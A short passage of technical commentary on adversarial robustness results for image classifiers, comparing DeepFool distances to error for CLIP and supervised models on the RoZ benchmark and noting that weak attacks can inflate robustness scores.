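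Scores above 50% for undefended networks suggest that the attack was too weak to find many of the errors. A stronger attack might bring all the scores close to zero, as AutoAttack did with CLIP, and could change the ranking. The networks were also trained differently, which can make gradients more or less useful to an attacker without changing which inputs the networks get wrong.

The RoZ benchmark's DeepFool results avoid part of this problem because they measure the distance to the nearest error. Wang, Jia and colleagues found median distances of 0.5 to 1.2 colour steps for the supervised models, four to ten times those for CLIP models of the same architecture, even though CLIP had a much larger training set. Some of the gap may come from pictures that CLIP misclassified before the attack, if their distance counts as zero.

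The same results include larger CLIP models trained on the same data. The median distance to an error rose from 0.05 colour steps for CLIP's ResNet-50 to 0.13 for the much larger ResNet-50x16, but DeepFool still reduced the larger model's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 8/255.
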